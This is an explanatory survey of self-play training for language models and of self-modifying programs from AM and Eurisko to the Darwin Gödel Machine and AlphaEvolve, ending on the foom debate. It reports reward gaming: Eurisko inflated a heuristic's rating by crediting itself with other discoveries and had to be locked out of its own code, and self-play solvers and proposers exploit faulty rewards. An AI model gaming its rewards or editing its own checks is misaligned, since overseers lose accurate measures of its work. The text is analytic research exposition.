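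In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six IMO problems. They scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

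AlphaProof had help that contestants don't get. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof quickly disproved almost all the wrong answers for two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the hardest. Each solution then took two to three days of practice on variants of the problem.

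### A proposer and a solver

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed human problems from reinforcement learning by giving one language model two roles. The *proposer* writes short Python programs with inputs for them, and the *solver* answers questions about these programs. Running a program gives the right answer, so the Python interpreter is the checker. Suppose the proposer writes a program that doubles a number and adds one. There are three types of question:

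- **Predict the output.** Given the program and the input 3, the solver should answer 7.
- **Find an input.** Given the program and the output 7, any input that produces 7 is correct.
- **Write the program.** Given a short description and examples such as 3 → 7 and 5 → 11, the solver writes a program, which must also work on examples it hasn't seen.

The system accepts a program only if it runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it.

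In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a model, one to write maths questions in ordinary language and the other to answer them. The second copy answers each question ten times, and the system treats its most common answer as correct, so this method doesn't need the interpreter either.

### Why half-solved problems pay best

R-Zero pays the proposer according to p, the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one:

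reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. As with XLand's tasks, the solver learns most when its attempts have mixed results. Its training algorithm scores each answer 1 or 0, subtracts the average score for that question, and uses the difference as a correction, making answers with a positive correction more likely. If five of ten answers are right, the correction is +0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one, and the sizes of the corrections add up to 5. If nine are right, the correction is +0.1 for each right answer and −0.9 for the wrong one, and the sizes add up to only 1.8.

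The table compares this with Absolute Zero's rule, which gives a reward of 1 − p, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. R-Zero counts an answer as right if it matches the most common answer.

| Right answers out of ten | Correction for each right answer | Total size of corrections | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | +0.7 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
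| 5 | +0.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | +0.3 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 9 | +0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's algorithm also divides the corrections by how widely the scores vary. This narrows the differences, but questions the solver gets right half the time still produce the largest total correction. Zhao and colleagues' formula rewards a problem that the solver gets right one time in ten almost twice as much as one it gets right half the time, although they describe the rule as favouring moderate difficulty. The harder problems produce smaller corrections overall but a larger one for each success.

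R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. It also reduces the proposer's reward for similarly worded questions. If 20 of the 100 questions in a batch resemble each other, the reward for each of them falls by 0.2.

### Gains by model

Both teams began with *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no further training. The table shows average scores out of 100. The last two columns show programming scores for Absolute Zero and general reasoning scores for R-Zero. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Meta makes the Llama models. OctoThinker is a Llama model with extra training.

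| Method | Base model | Maths before | Maths after | Other tests before | Other tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 3B Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
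| R-Zero | OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 23.0 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 31.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 34.5 |

With the 7B Coder model, Absolute Zero averaged 50.4 across maths and programming. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6. However, several models trained on human maths problems did better in maths, where the best scored 45.8.

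The most interesting result is how much practice on Python programs improved maths. Zhao and colleagues contrast their gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average gain of 0.65 for models trained on human programming problems. The comparison overstates the difference, because four of those six models started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at maths. The two that started from the same Coder model as the 15.2-point result gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, which is still far less.

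The scores also depend on how researchers run the tests. Huang and colleagues list 50.6 for the untrained Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 37.4 for the same model and test. That difference is larger than most of the gains in the table. Base models are often poor at presenting answers in the form a test expects, so some of the improvement may come from learning that form.

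A proposer can be useful without learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver of the ordinary 7B model, the overall average still rose from 39.8 to 45.4. It rose to 46.8 when both roles learned. In R-Zero, an untrained proposer produced about two-thirds of the maths gain for Qwen3 8B, but only about a third for the other three models.

### Zero-sum games with language models

The contest between proposer and solver is not zero-sum in either system, because the proposer earns little or nothing for a question the solver can never answer. SPIRAL, a method from 2025, instead has a language model play simple zero-sum games against itself, such as noughts and crosses and a three-card form of poker, and learn only from who wins. The model's maths scores improve even though it practises no maths problems. In Li and colleagues' comparison, SPIRAL raised Qwen3 4B's maths average from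 42.6 to 47.0, about the same as Absolute Zero's 46.4.

The rules of poker contain no algebra, but SPIRAL attributes the transfer to habits that help with both, such as working through cases and calculating expected values. A base model's human-written training text contains examples of these habits, and rewarding the model for winning games makes it use them more often.

Language Self-Play, a 2025 method from researchers at Meta and Berkeley, turned problem-setting into a zero-sum game. One role writes instructions, the other responds, and a separate model scores the response. The purely zero-sum version lowered the score of a model already trained with reinforcement learning, but a version that also rewarded both roles for the quality of the exchange raised the score.

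The minimax guarantee does not prevent this, because it applies to play within fixed rules. A Go player can win only with legal moves, but a model that writes instructions can lower the response's score by writing one that makes no sense.

### Gains that fade

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero improved models at first, but that scores fell after several rounds at every model size they tried. The model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round, and the one with 4 billion peaked after the third. In Li and colleagues' longer R-Zero runs, scores fell back towards the untrained model's level.

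Li and colleagues blame part of the decline on questions that differ only on the surface. For example, one question might ask how many of 8 animals are rabbits if the rest are chickens and there are 22 legs in total. Another might ask how many of 8 vehicles are cars if the rest are motorcycles and there are 22 wheels in total. The same calculation gives 3 for both. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it treats these questions as different. It also compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to old ones in later rounds. As training went on, the penalty fell while the actual repetition rose.

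The proposed remedy, R-Diverse, has another language model translate each question into a short program that leaves out story details such as rabbits and cars. It then penalises the proposer for questions whose programs resemble earlier ones, and mixes some old questions into the solver's training. With Qwen3 4B, it averaged 50.7 in maths after three rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero in the same tests, and 52.6 after five. This shows that the decline can be postponed, but five rounds are too few to show that it has been eliminated.

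R-Zero can also train the solver to give wrong answers, because it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, but six of the solver's ten answers are 12 and four are 15. R-Zero labels 12 as correct and trains the solver to give it. If eight answers are 12 and two are 15 the next time, the training reward rises because agreement has grown from 60% to 80%, even though accuracy has fallen from 40% to 20%. The same procedure would have helped if the majority had been right.

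### Filtering problems or rewarding answers

Many researchers have tried to prevent such failures by designing better rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that controlling which problems enter training matters more. They tested this on Qwen3 4B with a task from Absolute Zero, in which the proposer writes a Python program and an input for it, and the solver predicts the output.

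The experiment varied three things. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, and the system judged failure either by the true output or by whatever output the proposer claimed. The third was a filter that, when on, admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows the share of correct predictions on test problems.

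| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
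| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every version learned with the filter on, even the one whose rewards never used a true output, and every version failed in Python without it. Solvers rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer every time. When solvers were rewarded for true outputs, the proposer began writing programs whose output no solver can learn to predict, because it changed from run to run. For example, the output might depend on random numbers inside Python.

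The results in the tiny language limit the claim, because solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting level there without the filter. Pu and colleagues reply that the language serves the same purpose as the filter, since it cannot produce ambiguous programs. That is reasonable, but it changes the lesson to one about problems with definite answers, which training needs and a filter is one way to get. When the problems were sound, a correct reward was enough to prevent collapse.

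Small errors in the filter did damage that was hard to see at first. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. When they raised the share from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.004. An average over a wider set of tests still looked normal at 40%, so a researcher watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

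Other work supports part of this. Huang and colleagues removed the parts of R-Zero one at a time:

| Version of R-Zero | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.1 | 31.2 |
| Without filtering by difficulty | 47.4 | 26.7 |
| Without the repetition penalty | 45.8 | 28.7 |

Here the filter mattered more for general reasoning, but the penalty in the proposer's reward mattered more for maths. R-Zero's performance also declined with its filter in place. That filter checks whether the solver's own answers agree, whereas Pu and colleagues' filter runs the program. The results are therefore compatible if a filter needs information from outside the model.

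Running programs to check answers would not catch the problem that R-Diverse addresses either, since the rabbit and car problems both have definite answers. Pu and colleagues found a related limit. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the problems already there. They suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. A strict filter can therefore prevent collapse and still leave the solver with nothing new to learn, so rewards for variety may still be necessary.

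Pu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Plesner and colleagues, which used a fixed set of problems and found that a checker with up to 15% wrong labels did almost as well as a perfect one. In self-play, bad problems also influence what the proposer writes next, which may explain why smaller error rates do more harm there. Pu and colleagues tested only one small model, so the thresholds may differ for other models.

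### New ability or sharpening

Zhao and colleagues conclude that general reasoning skills can emerge without human-written problems in the subject. Sceptics think this kind of training mostly *sharpens* a model, making it more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

One way to tell the difference is to allow many attempts per problem. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, its average rises from 11% to 45%. With 200 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 98% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem,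 but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The models were trained on problems written by people, so the study is only indirect evidence about models that set their own.

Two results suggest that the benefit of self-set problems depends on what the base model already knows. Absolute Zero added 13 points to the overall average of its largest Qwen model but only 3 to Llama's. In *Survive or Collapse*, a model's score rose from 0.14 to 0.67 with rewards that never used a true answer. Rewarding agreement can make a common answer more common but doesn't indicate which answer is right, so the model must already have been able to produce most of the correct answers.

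AlphaProof provides the best evidence on the other side. Its search amounts to many attempts at each problem, which makes it a similar test. The fully trained network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with far more search. AlphaProof had a strict checker, 80 million problems and about 80,000 TPU-days of reinforcement learning, while R-Zero's main results come from 45 training steps. Short training may mostly make a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, while long training against a reliable checker may help it solve new ones. Nobody has yet shown the second effect in a system that sets all its own problems, because the main results for Absolute Zero and R-Zero measure accuracy per attempt, which rises in either case.

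The distinction also matters less for long tasks than it seems to. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the proof about once in a thousand attempts. Sharpening its accuracy on each step to 95% raises this to about 60%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now complete a proof that was practically out of reach, and can practise on harder proofs that depend on it.

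### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in these papers means that the reinforcement learning used no human-written problems or answers. The base model had already learned from a large amount of human text, including textbooks, exam questions and code. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and could still play legal moves, because its simulator ruled out illegal ones. A language model with random weights would produce nonsense, and almost none of it would run as Python.

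| System | Simulator or rules | Score | Human data | Hand-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean | Completed proofs, shorter ones preferred | Code and mathematical text, human proofs, about a million problems | Network, search, translation and variant systems |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | Correct outputs, inputs or programs | Base model's training text | Three question types, program checks, both rewards |
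| R-Zero | None | Agreement with the most common answer | Base model's training text | Instructions to both roles, difficulty filter, repetition penalty |
| SPIRAL | Rules of simple games | Win or loss | Base model's training text | Choice of games, training procedure |

Some systems bring in further human data through their tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) presents a proposer and solver that learn to answer questions by searching for information. No person writes the questions or answers, but the system depends on external search, and people wrote much of what such a search returns. R-Diverse needs two additional trained models to compare its questions.

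People also decide when to stop training. R-Zero's scores rise and then fall, so someone has to find the best round, which can't be identified from how often the solver's answers agree with each other. Huang and colleagues found it using tests made from human-written problems.

The checker sets a further limit. Absolute Zero can practise anything that a short, repeatable Python program can express, which covers a great deal of mathematics and programming. But the interpreter can only confirm what a program does, not that the program is useful or that a question about it was worth asking. Hubert and colleagues describe a similar gap between solving set problems and research mathematics, where people also have to invent new concepts and judge which are interesting.

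## Programs that rewrite their own code

AlphaProof relies on people to invent mathematical concepts and judge which are interesting. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, completed AM, a program that did both for a while. When AM stopped producing good ideas, he concluded that its methods had to develop along with its concepts and built a successor, Eurisko, that could revise its own methods. Self-play, by contrast, leaves the learning procedure as people wrote it. Later systems that rewrite code differ mainly in how much of it they may change and what determines whether a change is an improvement.

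### AM and why it stalled

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, began with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for finding and rating new concepts. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to try a more general version of any concept with few examples. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) recounts how AM moved from sets to whole numbers, and then to addition and multiplication. A heuristic to study the inverse of interesting operations led it from multiplication to divisors. Another, to look at extreme cases, led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

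After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat first blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and not for number theory, but adding new ones raised the share only slightly.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, traced both AM's success and its failure to the way it represented concepts. Each concept was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was too. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a short Lisp program often produce useful mathematics. As AM built concepts on top of one another,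 their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change mostly produced nonsense.

Haase partly rebuilt both programs at MIT and found a more specific fault, which he described in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM got from sets to numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which replaced every element of a collection with the same token, so that any five things became five Ts. Lenat himself named these collections "Numbers". CANONIZE could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between lists, and its output had no structure left for it to work on, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can use the concepts it forms to form more. His explanation is compatible with Lenat and Brown's, because long definitions and structureless tokens both leave the program with results it cannot build on.

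### Heuristics that change heuristics

Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could examine and modify another. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, gives an example. A heuristic labelled H12 had worked many times, and a second heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. Eurisko therefore replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. The new version passed its first, rough test of relevance much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It permanently kept one that prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

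Lenat had expected it to be easy for Eurisko to modify its own heuristics, but for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic was originally an IF block and a THEN block of Lisp code, and many blocks were over a page long. They had the same problem as AM's late concepts, but worse. Over about six years, Lenat divided the blocks into many small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and Eurisko began producing useful heuristics. The program eventually added some new kinds of parts itself, but Lenat had created most of the language that made its self-modification work.

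Eurisko could also edit the code that chose its next task, but this always introduced bugs. One heuristic got almost the highest possible rating by adding its name to the list of discoverers of every highly rated conjecture. Lenat finally had to prevent the program from editing a small part of its code.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of warships. They had to set about 50 features for each ship, and a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the rules, weapons and types of damage. Eurisko then altered fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules.

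This was close to self-play, since each new fleet fought the previous one and a few earlier ones. It also went in circles, as StarCraft programs later did. When that happened, Eurisko kept the competing design rules but lowered their ratings, then tried a very different fleet.

The contest's designers had modelled it on a computer and concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best. Most entrants brought a fleet like that, and Lenat gave Eurisko one to start from. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small weapons. In a typical battle, this fleet lost about 50 ships and destroyed all 20 of its opponent's. It won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game.

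The organisers then changed the game's rules, which made many of Eurisko's design rules useless. Its more general heuristics still worked, including one that recommended choosing values near an extreme but not at it. In 1982 Eurisko won again, mostly with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had published the final rules only about a week before the event, too late for a search like the first year's. Some of what Eurisko had learned under the old rules therefore carried over to the new ones.

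Eurisko's discoveries were no use outside the game, however, because most were loopholes in the rules, as Lenat acknowledges. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, a rule that does not apply to a real navy. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat also supervised the search closely. Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours of computing time, and about every 12 hours he deleted heuristics he considered bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He assigned 60% of the credit for the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs, while he noticed the value of some of them and removed errors that would have wasted much of its time. Although the wins are good evidence that a person and a program can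 succeed together, they are weak evidence that a program can revise its own methods unsupervised.

Eurisko's results in other fields were uneven. It found a compact new device for three-dimensional computer chips, working at a level of detail chosen by an expert. In mathematics it repeated many of AM's discoveries but found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because mathematicians had already searched these fields thoroughly. He recommended fields that people had barely explored and that a computer could simulate. Traveller fits that description better than most human work does.

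### Changing only on proof

Eurisko kept a change if it seemed to work. The *Gödel machine*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would make a change only after proving that the change was beneficial. It is a mathematical design, and nobody has built a practical version that meets this requirement.

A Gödel machine's starting software contains a problem solver and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things turn out. It also contains axioms, formal statements that describe the hardware, the software and what the designers know about the environment. *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, describes a proof searcher that generates pairs of proofs and programs until a proof shows that using the program to rewrite the software would increase utility. The machine then makes the change, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

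The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. *Gödel Machines* bases its claim that every rewrite is globally optimal on this condition. The condition is meant to keep the system from getting stuck, as it could if it accepted any improvement and a small gain led it away from a larger one. The guarantee depends on the axioms being true and the benefit being provable.

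Such a proof is conceivable for the Nim game described earlier. Someone could work through every course that learning might take at rates of 0.5 and 0.1, and show which rate leads to the right moves sooner. But if the machine is an agent built on a language model, and the change gives it a tool for running tests, a proof would need a formal account of how the model would react across its future tasks, and nobody has one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that there is also a theoretical obstacle, because no procedure can decide in general whether a change to a program improves it.

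*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. This applies only to improvements that come with a proof. Stockfish's contributors have gained hundreds of Elo points without proofs, by testing each change over thousands of games.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues did the same for a coding agent and replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one agent, a language model in a simple harness with one tool that runs commands and another that views or replaces whole files. The agent may change anything in its own Python code, including its tools, its instructions to the model and the order of its steps.

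The model's weights and the test problems, which people chose, stay fixed. The agent also cannot edit the *archive* (the collection of all working versions so far) or the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues say agents could in principle rewrite the code that trains their own model, but the researchers left this out because of the cost and complexity.

Each round has four steps:

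1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours high scores and versions with few offspring, and every version keeps some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

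In a simplified form of the first step, each version's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. A version that scores 50% and has four offspring gets a weight of 10, while a version that scores 30% and has none gets 30. The weaker version is three times as likely to be the next parent because the system has not yet tried modifying it.

Testing also happens in stages to save money. In the main experiment, a new agent first attempted ten problems from SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in existing Python projects. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. Only agents that solved over 40% of these 60 problems and ranked among the two best in the archive attempted further problems, for a total of 200.

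### Eighty rounds

The run on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and lasted 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The first agent solved 20.0% of the problems, and the best agent at the end solved 50.0%.

Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. A search that always continued from the current best version would not have built on either. Another version, number 24, was the ancestor of a large group of later agents.

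One change let the agent view selected lines of a file, and another let it replace specific text without rewriting the whole file. Later versions made several attempts at a problem, took earlier attempts into account and had a model choose the best solution. Any experienced programmer would recognise these ideas, but the system found and implemented them itself, and determined which implementations helped.

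A second run used Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the run, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Such a drop is normal after choosing the best of many candidates on a small test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

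### Two experiments with parts removed

Zhang and colleagues repeated the process several times, removing a different main feature each time. In one version the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working agent. A single bad change then made all later improvements harder, and the system did much worse.

The other version kept the archive but had the original agent write every modification. This tests whether the original agent could have made all the same changes, which would mean the system was only searching through designs, or whether improved agents are better at making changes, which would make part of the gain recursive. Scores rose in the early rounds but soon levelled off, well before those of the full system.

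This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than the self-play systems did, for a reason specific to programming. An agent that can replace one line without disturbing the rest of a file makes fewer mistakes in its own code as well as in other people's. Zhang and colleagues describe this link between coding scores and the ability to self-modify as a key assumption of their work. The Polyglot run tested this assumption less directly, because o3-mini solved the test problems while Claude 3.5 Sonnet modified the agent's code.

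Zhang, Yuan and Zhang take the stricter view that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. The experiment with the original agent suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine did so to a limited extent. But its best agent uses the same model as its first, and the rule for choosing parents is also the same, so there is a limit to how much it can improve through better tools.

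The results don't show the system improving faster over time. Zhang and colleagues report that it kept improving, and they leave open whether it would continue to in a longer run. They describe it as a step towards self-accelerating AI, which they hope later versions will achieve.

### Other models and other tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on the model or the problems used to find them.

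| Test | First agent | Best agent from the run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent from the Polyglot run | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gain carried over well to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model from the same company. The newer model did no better than the old one with the first agent's crude tools, so its advantage appeared only with the improved design. Only a third of the gain remained with o3-mini, a model from another company.

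The agent that developed on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, and the difference between 20.0% and 24.5% is nine of 200 problems, which could be chance. Transfer may have been weaker because Polyglot problems mostly require writing a solution in a single file, which gives an agent less practice at navigating a large project. Agents that developed only on Python problems also did well in other programming languages.

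All of these tasks are programming, so the results are not evidence about other kinds of task. Memorised answers alone would not explain why one agent solved two and a half times as many SWE-bench problems as the other, because both used the same model. Memorisation could still have inflated both scores, since the problems were probably in the model's training data.

People had worked on the same tasks, so the system's results can be compared directly with theirs. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench result others had reproduced. On Polyglot, the system started below Aider and ended far above it. Aider is a coding assistant that people had developed for over a year while testing it on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, the system remained behind the best closed commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to those agents' elaborate handmade techniques and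 to the limits of the models that modified the system's code. The harness that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself for NetHack suggests that models have since become less limited in this respect.

### Changing the selection rule and the editor

Later systems alter parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by evaluating each version's *clade*, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Suppose agent A scores 45% and its offspring average 40%, while agent B scores 35% and its offspring average 50%. A rule based on each agent's own score favors A, but the clade rule favors B because B has been the better starting point for improvement. A version's value as a starting point is closer to what a Gödel machine would try to prove than its own score is, although people still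 wrote the new rule.

Live-SWE-Agent, which the same survey describes, creates and revises its own tools while solving a problem, instead of running a long search between tasks. Improving this way takes much less compute, but a tool written for one problem may be of little use for the next.

Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could improve its editing tools but not redesign the process of choosing and testing changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that systems of this kind have produced gains across different domains, which would address the main limitation of a system tested only on code. Eurisko's designer had also let it edit its control code, but this produced only bugs. Language models write far more reliable code than Eurisko's mutation rules did, which may be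 why the idea has become workable.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The agents above rewrite their own harness. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly rewrites other programs, some of which help produce the next model. Chen and colleagues describe it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies code that scores the result. Gemini models propose changes, and the scoring code tests them. Good versions go into a pool, which the models use to propose further changes. Gemini's weights, the scoring code and the overall search procedure stay fixed.

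Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one computing routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of the total, the routine accounted for roughly 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Further gains would have to come from other parts of the process, each with its own limit.

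Gemini helped to speed up the training of its successors, so this is a real loop, but it is slow. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said the feedback took months. If every new model cut another 1% from training time, training would be about 10% shorter after ten models. A faster routine also produces the same model sooner or more cheaply, but does not by itself make that model better at finding the next improvement.

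The company said AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise such routines from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. The same search method worked on problems in mathematics, data-centre scheduling and chip design, but each problem needed its own scoring code, and each program it found solved only the problem it was written for.

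### A learned rule for learning

In DiscoRL, which DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, a second neural network produces the targets towards which training moves the estimates. In the earlier self-play programs (the Nim program, TD-Gammon and MuZero), people chose the targets.

Many agents play many games, and each adjusts its own network towards targets that the second network supplies. The system then adjusts the second network so that agents learning from it score higher. The agents also make some predictions whose meaning people didn't specify, and the second network determines what they learn to predict. People still chose the form of the agents' outputs, the method for adjusting the second network, and the games and their scoring.

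DeepMind's researchers discovered one such rule on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed human-designed rules, including MuZero's. They then used it unchanged to train new agents on ProcGen, a collection of games with generated levels that they had not used to discover the rule, and it beat the human-designed rules there too. A larger and more varied set of games produced a better rule.

DiscoRL is strong evidence that a computer can improve a learning method and that the improvement can apply beyond the games used to find it. A trained chess network is useless for shogi, but a learning rule can train a new network for each game. But all the test games were simulations with a score, like the games used to discover the rule. DiscoRL is also not recursive, because none of the agents it trains helps to design a better rule.

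### What decides that a change is better

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed | Test of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Concepts, heuristics and most of its code | Small protected core | Simulations, its own ratings, Lenat's review |
| Gödel machine | All of its code | The starting goal, unless it proves that a change serves that goal | Proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and workflow | Model weights, test problems, archive, selection rule | Share of coding problems solved |
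| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | Model weights, scoring code, search procedure | Scoring code |
| DiscoRL | The rule that sets learning targets | Games, form of the agents' outputs, method of adjusting the rule | Game scores |

The signals in the last column explain much of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues rank such signals from formal checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that systems with higher-ranked signals improve more. The three modern systems in the table all improved by running code and measuring what happened. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, when a model criticises and revises its own answers, they usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often get worse.

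The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another recent successor, starts to change the test as well. It develops its evaluators alongside its agents, in separate periods so that the target does not shift constantly. This could help once agents can solve every problem in a fixed set, because they then all get the same score. But it also makes progress harder to measure, since an agent that scores 60% under a new evaluator may be better or worse than one that scored 50% under the old one. Comparing them requires testing both on the same problems.

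## Would an AI that improves its own code become generally capable?

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved at programming, the only skill its designers tested. Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about where a far more powerful self-improving system would lead. They use the word *foom* for the possibility that one AI system rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, and AlphaGo Zero gave them new evidence to disagree about. Their dispute combines the claim that self-improvement accelerates, so that each gain brings the next one sooner, with the claim that it produces general capability. Either could be true without the other, since a system might improve ever faster at programming alone, or people might slowly build a general system by hand.

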